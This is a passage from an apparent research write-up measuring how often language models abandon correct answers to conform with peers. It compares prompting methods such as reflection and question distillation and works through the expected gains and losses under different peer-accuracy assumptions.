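| Reflection | 7.9 | 15.3 |

The devil's advocate's benefit could be due to chance, and 14 of the 23 models kept fewer correct answers with it. A dissenter who gave the correct answer was much more effective and reduced conformity from 22.8% to 15.3%, but the prompt writer would have to know the answer to add one. Prompts didn't help in KAIROS either. Average accuracy among peers was about 52% with or without the empowered persona, and it was 48% with a version of reflection.

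Reflection avoids the most errors, but it also loses more corrections than question distillation, so it isn't always the best choice. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly on its own. If its peers are always wrong, reflection saves about 5.9 correct answers (7.9% of 75) and question distillation about 3.8. If its peers are always right, reflection loses about 3.8 corrections (15.3% of 25) and question distillation about 1.5.

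Now suppose that unanimous groups are wrong 30% of the time, regardless of whether the model is right. Reflection then reduces the model's correct answers by about 0.9 per 100 questions, while question distillation increases them by about 0.1. Reflection does better than question distillation only if unanimous groups are wrong more than about 53% of the time. If they are wrong less than about 27% of the time, the model does better without either method.
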